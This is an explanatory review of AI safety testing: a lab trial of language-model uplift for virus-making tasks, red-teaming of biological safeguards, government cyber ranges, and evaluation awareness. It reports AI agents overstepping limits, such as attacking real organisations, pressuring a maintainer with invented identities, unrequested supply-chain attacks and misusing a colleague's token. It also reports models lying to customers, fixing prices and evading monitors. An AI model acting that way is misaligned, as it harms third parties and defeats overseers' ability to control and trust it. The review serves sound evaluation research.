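The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff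 who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers chose a virus that does not cause disease and kept the tasks separate. The preregistered main measure was the share of people who completed three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

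The table also gives the results for each task. The risk ratio is the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them, so a ratio above 1 means the success rate was higher with the models.

| Task | Internet only | With language models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
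| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Main measure: cells, DNA and virus | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and the group with language models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant: 80% succeeded with language models and 62.5% without.

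Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step than of the group without them. The models may have helped people start the tasks and get further without helping more of them finish in eight weeks.

### What nine successes can show

The main result rests on nine people, so the interval around the risk ratio is wide. Two more successes in the group with language models would have put that group ahead. The data are compatible with language models cutting a novice's chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

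Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes. They chose the number of participants assuming that 18.8% would succeed without language models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. Because five participants succeeded without language models, at least 13 of the 77 with them had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant.

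After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers analysed all five tasks together. They estimate that language models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the models help at all. For the three tasks in the main measure, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though the raw ratio was 0.79.

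The estimate is higher than the raw ratio because the method uses results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. That is reasonable if language models help about equally with each task. But most of the successes came from the easiest tasks, measuring liquids and growing cells, and these results may not predict how much the models help with the hard ones. The upper limit of 2.62 is useful evidence against a very large average effect from these models, though it depends on the same assumption.

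The participants had roughly the background that Anthropic describes in CB-1, so the trial is directly relevant to that threshold. The trial cannot settle whether a model crosses the threshold, partly because Anthropic does not define how much help is "significant" and researchers have not agreed on a figure. Multiplying the chance of success by 1.4 would matter little if nearly every novice still failed, but it would matter more if many people tried or if a single success could kill a very large number of people.

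### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

Before the trial began, language models had outperformed experts on several written biology tests, which used questions that experts wrote in technical language. The trial instead tested novices, who had to think of the right question, notice when an answer was wrong and do the laboratory work by hand.

Language models gave participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and materials, errors that an expert might have caught. Participants with language models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but took about as long to request the right ones.

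Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn physical techniques more easily from a demonstration than from text. Over the eight weeks, people with access to language models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have been useful.

The novices may also have got less help from the models than the models could give. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a model could have used a photograph to judge whether cells looked healthy. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so low use alone probably does not explain the result. Better training might help, and a determined attacker could practise for longer than four hours.

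In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attempt. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial therefore did not test whether language models would help someone obtain supplies or set up a laboratory.

The results are also weak evidence about the models on sale when the paper appeared. Participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. They also mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors with genetic sequences. Assembling DNA was among the steps that stopped most participants, so reducing those errors could raise the completion rate far more than it raises scores on written tests.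 Manual skill may remain an obstacle, however, and only another trial could show how much the newer models help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### How to specify an attack on safeguards

Hong and colleagues turned off the safety classifiers that would normally screen people's requests. Red-teaming can test how hard it is to get past such classifiers, but a red team's report can establish this only if it specifies the attacker's skill, the time allowed, what the attacker knew about the defences, and what counted as a successful attack.

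Red-teaming biological safeguards requires knowledge of biology as well as skill at manipulating models, because someone has to judge whether an answer would help an attacker or only sounds dangerous. A team without a biologist could report a harmless answer as a breach or overlook a serious one.

More time helps a red team because it can learn about the defences from each failed attempt. A team that already knows how the classifiers work will find flaws sooner than an outsider would, so its results exaggerate what most criminals could do in a week. But an outsider might have months, or information from a former employee, and finding flaws quickly helps a developer fix them.

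Whether safeguards pass a red-teaming test can depend on what counts as a successful attack. Getting a single forbidden answer is a low standard, since a weapons project would require help with many steps. Testers therefore often look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. They also need to decide whether the method must get past only the model's refusals or the whole system, including the monitoring that can lead to a ban. An attack that gets past the refusals is less useful if the attacker's account is closed after three questions.

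### What government testers needed, and what OpenAI changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a team with expertise in both biosecurity and attacking AI systems that tried to find universal jailbreaks.

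AISI had much more access than a real attacker would have. OpenAI provided helpful-only models, unreleased versions of its safeguards and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans accounts and turned off some defences so that the testers could test others separately. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without this help.

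The two teams worked in rounds, meeting about once a week. AISI attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained some classifiers further. It also tested its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. Testing the complete product was particularly useful because it revealed settings that let harmful material through without the monitoring system checking it.

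By the end, AISI still found universal jailbreaks that evaded the full system. But they required sophisticated techniques, and AISI triggered many warnings in the monitoring system while developing them. According to OpenAI, AISI considers the safeguards substantially stronger than they were at the start.

The warnings matter because the banning system would have been on for a real attacker. As a hypothetical example, if each warning independently carried a 5% chance of a ban, an attacker who triggered 100 warnings would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of keeping the account. This protection is weaker if the attacker can easily open new accounts. It also fails if someone else has already developed the attack and shares it, since later users don't have to trigger the same warnings.

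The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests OpenAI's models for chemical and biological abilities, but its published red-teaming with OpenAI in 2025 concerned the security of ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and at first believed that attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

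The effort needed to break safeguards is a better measure than pass or fail, because testers usually find some way past them. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours across three other campaigns against its biological safeguards, but gives no hours for AISI or CAISI. It also does not say how long the first and last universal jailbreaks took to find. If the teams had the same skill and access, those two times would show how much harder the safeguards had become to break.

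## Government cyber tests: the UK AI Security Institute on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, also measures how well models can attack computer networks. It began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat and now uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that resemble a real company's. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of these networks from start to finish. In July, models in another AISI test targeted real people and organisations on the internet, so testers had to reconsider how realistic such tests should be.

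### The Last Ones

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later AISI results on expert tasks of 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score falls between the two figures for Mythos Preview, so these challenges do not show which model is better at hacking.

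Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attacker has to complete dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test whether models can carry out such an attack. It has 32 steps, from the first survey of a corporate network to complete control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack, so the test did not cover how an intruder would get in. In its account, AISI does not specify which of the model's safeguards were off, which matters mainly for interpreting the failed runs. In its July, September and December tests, AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' underlying ability.

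Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps over 10 runs and never completed it. GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10 runs. In May, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

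The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that no model had done so before. The first version of Mythos Preview had failed, but AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office-computing part of the range and had little chance to try.

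The Last Ones is also easier than many real networks. Nobody defends it, it lacks common defensive tools, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, and could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended networks.

### What ten runs can show

Three successes in ten suggest a success rate of 30%, but ten runs are a small sample. Suppose the runs are independent and each has the same chance of success, $p$. The standard exact method, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, finds the lowest and highest values of $p$ that fit the result reasonably well. At the lower limit, $p_L$, three or more successes in ten would occur only 2.5% of the time. At the upper limit, $p_U$, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

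$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{10-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{10-k}=0.025$$

Solving these gives limits of about 7% and 65%. The limits for the other models in the table were calculated the same way. Opus 4.6 never succeeded, so it needs only an upper limit.

| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
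| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Up to 26% (one-sided) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap a great deal. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had nine successes in 20 runs between them. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. By itself, the rise from three to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, since the earlier checkpoint had failed there.

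For Opus 4.6, the chance of ten failures in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$. The upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10}=0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26$$

Opus 4.6 could therefore succeed about one time in four and still fail all ten runs by chance. An attacker who made ten attempts with such a model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper limit on the success rate to 5%, AISI would have needed 59 failures in a row, which would have used up to 5.9 billion tokens.

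Recording that a run stopped at step 16 is more informative than recording only that it failed. Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.6 by six steps when steps are counted. But a model that gets stuck on one step may never reach the next, so ten runs of 32 steps are not equivalent to 320 separate tests.

The intervals describe how often a model succeeds within AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, which an attacker with more money could exceed. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with more tokens.

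### OpenAI's Critical designation

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties the company's safeguards to capability thresholds, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. One is to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

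A cyber range with strong defences would test the second condition directly. AISI had not yet published results from one when OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cited none of AISI's range results and relied on its own benchmarks and expert assessments.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August after a few days of internal tests, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, making Astra the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than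 GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In the expert-led assessments, it discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into complete attacks.

This is strong evidence of skill, but it covers only one browser and one operating system, which hardly count as "many" systems. OpenAI does not specify which condition Astra met or how much the experts contributed. If OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the side of caution, as Anthropic did when it treated Mythos 5 as having crossed its lower biological threshold despite mixed scores.

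Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, found a large but uneven improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on challenges with real software and hardware rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Sol's rate hardly changed across the first three levels, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for models.

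The Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security.

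These protections address the risk that criminals will use the model and the risk that the model will attack something on its own initiative. Evaluators had encountered the second risk in July.

### Tests that reached real systems

While comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran a single challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

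AISI had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, which means they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had a recent warning. On 21 July, a week before it discovered the incident, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

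AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but it did not fully state that limit in its instructions. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend.

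In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task look impossible within the permitted scope. That may have pushed the agents towards more extreme methods, but it cannot explain all of the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not detect unusual traffic until 28 July. AISI then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

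Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages, accounts and other material on a public site that later agents found and used. A confidence interval around either figure would therefore be misleading. AISI could not say how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere, or when the agents recognised that their targets were real.

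Irregular meant to keep the models in its tests offline and told them they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the environment and left it connected. The fictional target in one challenge happened to share its name with a real web domain. An OpenAI model attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular informed OpenAI on 29 July and paused the tests.

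Anthropic disclosed a similar problem that month. During its cyber evaluations, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems because a misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment online. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes this incident alongside AISI's later work.

Clearer instructions might have prevented some of what happened at AISI. They would probably have helped little at Irregular, where the model had been told to attack a target by that name and that everything it could reach was simulated. Only a technical barrier, or someone checking the network before the test, would have reliably protected the real site.

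### Testing for the same behaviour in a simulation

AISI next tested GPT-6 Astra for this kind of behaviour in a simulation, before the model's public release and with the cyber classifiers off. It counted unrequested supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people use. According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while Sol did so 6.3% of the time and Astra 29.2%.

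If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Two models equally likely to attack would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, unless AISI used far fewer runs for one of the models.

Ambiguity in the test may explain part of Astra's rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. But in some of these cases, Astra wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Help Net Security reported that Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

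OpenAI's tests gave the opposite ranking. *Path to Astra* describes "honeypot" tests, which gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although the system card included them.

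Both results can be true, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to overstep. OpenAI had modelled its honeypots on the incident in July when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model could learn to avoid that kind of overstepping and still overstep in other ways. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how the honeypots related to Astra's training. It also added a warning, which AISI's result supports, that finding no failures in a test does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

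The main weakness of AISI's result is evaluation awareness, which could bias the rate in either direction. If Astra recognised the simulation, it might have behaved better than it would elsewhere, or worse because it knew nothing it attacked was real. Partly because of the earlier incidents, AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

### Realistic conditions and containment

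After the July incident, AISI stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber ranges. Staff must now justify access for each test, and AISI began building controls over which parts of the internet an agent can reach. It also began introducing live monitoring that can block actions outside the test's scope, and extra checks that the intended route to a solution works.

Developers also changed their terms for outside testing. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees the scope of tests, how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and when a test must stop. It also wanted clearer rules on isolation, handling passwords and other credentials, and reporting incidents. In August, it promised to recommend security controls to outside testers. Anthropic disclosed in a post on 31 August that it had temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. Irregular began work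 on a white paper about containing such tests.

Most of these changes are sensible, but they have drawbacks. While external tests are on hold, outsiders learn less about a developer's models, which the developer may still be improving. OpenAI's review also covers decisions that affect how much its evaluators can find out. If OpenAI refused to lower a safeguard, the public would have difficulty telling whether it did so because the evaluator's network was insecure or because the result would be embarrassing.

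AISI's December results suggest that a capability test can still work when the model is contained. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with much stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Without internet access, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

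The perfect scores support a stronger conclusion than the results on The Last Ones did, even with so few runs. The one-sided 95% lower limit on the success rate is $0.05^{1/12}$, or about 78%, for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Successful runs were also typically cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

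Zero Energy comes closer to meeting OpenAI's second Critical condition than anything in *Path to Astra*. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they devised new techniques to reach it. The result supports OpenAI's designation, though it came three months after it.

But the range had no security team to respond to alerts, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. It also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

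AISI made a mistake in this test too. It intended the models to start outside the network and work their way in, but a router misconfiguration let them reach protected internal services immediately. The runs therefore showed what an attacker can do from a foothold inside the network, but not whether the models could have gained that foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

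This error weakened a conclusion but harmed nobody, because the range was offline. Irregular's configuration error, by contrast, led a model to attack a real website. Testers will keep making such mistakes, which is a strong argument for isolating dangerous tests by default. Supplying tools in advance can restore some of the lost realism, but an isolated test may still underestimate a model, since a real attacker can look things up online.

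Containment is a bigger drawback in tests of behaviour, because models may act differently when they recognise a test. AISI's July runs involved real targets, but AISI could not determine when the agents understood that the targets were real, so the runs exposed strangers to an attack for a modest gain in evidence. OpenAI has tried a safer way to make tests realistic. It used more than 54,000 tasks from its own internal use of Codex in a simulation, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model is probably less likely to recognise a test built from real tasks than one built on an invented network, but an outside evaluator would need OpenAI's internal records to repeat the exercise.

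## Testing for hidden misbehaviour: Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

In January 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its preliminary tests found nothing seriously wrong, but Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. The model often remarked that it might be in a test, and Apollo did not think its good behaviour under those conditions was much evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

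A model with a disposition to deceive can pass a test of honesty by recognising the test and behaving well until it is over. Recognising a test does not help a model pass if the test measures an ability the model lacks.

### From test behaviour to real use

Evaluators who count how often a model misbehaves in tests usually want to infer how often it would misbehave in real use. This inference assumes that the tests offer opportunities to misbehave like those in real use. It also assumes that the model acts as it would if it believed the situation was real, and evaluation awareness breaks this assumption.

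Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Let $r$ be its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and $u$ its rate in the others. The evaluator observes only the mixture:

$$b = a\,r + (1-a)\,u$$

In real use the model will usually believe its situation is real, so $u$ is the rate that matters. Suppose the evaluator sees no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs. If the model never recognised the test, $u$ is probably below 0.3%, by the same 95% calculation that gave a limit of 26% for Opus 4.6's ten failed attacks on The Last Ones. If it recognised the test in 99% of the runs, only the other ten count, and the limit is again 26%. If it recognised the test in every run, the results put no limit on $u$.

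An evaluator who does not know $a$ cannot tell which limit applies. The runs that count may also be the least informative, because a scenario that strongly encourages misbehaviour is often contrived.

Misbehaviour in a test can also give a misleading picture of how a model would behave in real use. Andon Labs tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business. It told Opus 4.6 to do what it took to maximise profits, and found that the model fixed prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds. The model may have treated the exercise as a game, and nobody knows whether it would have cheated real customers.

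### Apollo's two checkpoints

According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Since 24 January was a Saturday, Apollo had at most eight full working days before the day of release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen reports that Apollo has indicated its actual testing time was shorter than the dates suggest.

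In that time Apollo found no "egregious misalignment", but it observed high levels of verbalised evaluation awareness, meaning that the model explicitly remarked on being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. In a summary written with Anthropic, Apollo warned that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

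I think Apollo was right to decline, because many readers would have taken a report of no egregious misalignment as a pass, whatever caveats came with it. But Anthropic released the model ten days after sending the second checkpoint, which shows how little an outside evaluator's doubts could affect the schedule.

Anthropic had evidence that Apollo lacked, including some from real work. It used another Claude model to monitor about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions as a programming assistant for its staff. The monitor flagged occasional recklessness, such as aggressive searches for login credentials, but nothing worse. In one case that staff reported, the model used another employee's access token that it had found on an internal system. A model doing real work has less reason to suspect a test, so Apollo's objection applies less to this evidence. However, ordinary programming offers few chances for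 serious betrayal, and a monitor can miss misbehaviour.

AISI also tested an early snapshot, over three working days, and did report results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes its method, in which the model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. AISI found no sabotage by Opus 4.6. It cautioned that the model might sabotage research only very rarely, or only when confident it wouldn't be caught, and that evaluation awareness complicated the result.

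Other evaluators have had similarly little time. The table uses a compilation that miclchen made with Claude's help and only spot-checked. It covers only tests with a disclosed length, so it may not be typical of the industry. "Not stated" means the compilation lists no particular gap.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time | What the evaluator lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | The final model: METR tested an earlier checkpoint |
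| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (OpenAI gives 15 days) | Time: METR described it as "only three weeks" |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | The final model: AISI tested an early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Tests of dangers other than sabotage of safety research |
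| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | At most 8 working days | Time to develop further experiments |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Not stated |

All of these windows are shorter than the European code's 20 business days. But a longer window alone would not have been enough, because the experiments that deal most directly with evaluation awareness also require access to a model's reasoning or internals.

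### Recognising a test and mentioning it

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having one model read another's reasoning and flag remarks about being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's research, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The higher figure comes from Apollo's work with OpenAI.

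Such rates depend heavily on the test. Apollo also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs in some of its scheming tests, so the rise to 20.6% does not measure the effect of training alone. A comparison within one model's training is more informative. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training.

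A falling rate is harder to interpret, because the model may have stopped recognising tests or only stopped mentioning them. AISI's results for Opus 4.6 point to the second explanation:

| AISI's measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies a single test interaction as a test, when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the test out of a pair of conversations, when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |

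The jump from 12.5% to 45.5% overstates the improvement if Opus 4.6 simply became more likely to answer "test". The paired question avoids this problem because one of the two conversations is always a test, so guessing gives 50%. On that measure, Opus 4.6 is only moderately better than Opus 4.5, but it certainly did not get worse as its remarks became rarer.

The 2.3% is also hard to reconcile with the "high levels" Apollo saw in the same model. Apollo published no figure, and the two groups used different scenarios and possibly different snapshots. A developer could make its model seem much more or less aware by choosing which of these results to quote.

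Li and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, measured only how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model closed questions about where the transcripts came from. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

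Some apparent skill at spotting tests can come from how it is measured. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well for one model could leave another performing near chance. The results also depended on which model had written the real conversations. Every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so an evaluator who mixes conversations from several models partly measures whether the judge recognises a writing style. Asking a model about tests also introduces the idea of a test, so a model that answers correctly may never have considered the possibility during the original task.

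Researchers therefore also look for signs of test awareness in a model's activations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that Anthropic's methods detected unverbalised awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for explicit remarks. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the model's system card, gives a rate of about 29% for transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The figures probably differ partly because the methods and tests differ, but a reader could reasonably take any of them as the model's rate of test awareness.

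The trend in later models is mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also found that awareness and reasoning about grading appeared to have only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour. It introduced more detailed measurements for Mythos 5, which showed significant awareness but did not always express it.

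OpenAI has found a related problem in GPT-6 Astra, which has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in evaluations and evade the monitors, it did so undetected. The absence of incriminating reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour, though the test does not show that Astra would hide anything without being told to.

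### What happens when a model stops suspecting a test

Measuring awareness does not establish whether it affects behaviour. For that, an evaluator has to change the model's belief and watch what it does.

Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to test whether reasoning about being evaluated changed its behaviour. Removing such reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The different starting rates suggest that the two experiments used different sets of runs. Because o3 misbehaved more when its reasoning did not mention being evaluated, an evaluator who ignored this effect would have underestimated the risk, perhaps by nearly half.

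The finding may not hold for other models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work on open models in which the same kind of editing had little or no effect on answers. The model may also be reacting to the oddness of reasoning it did not write, as well as to the content of the edit.

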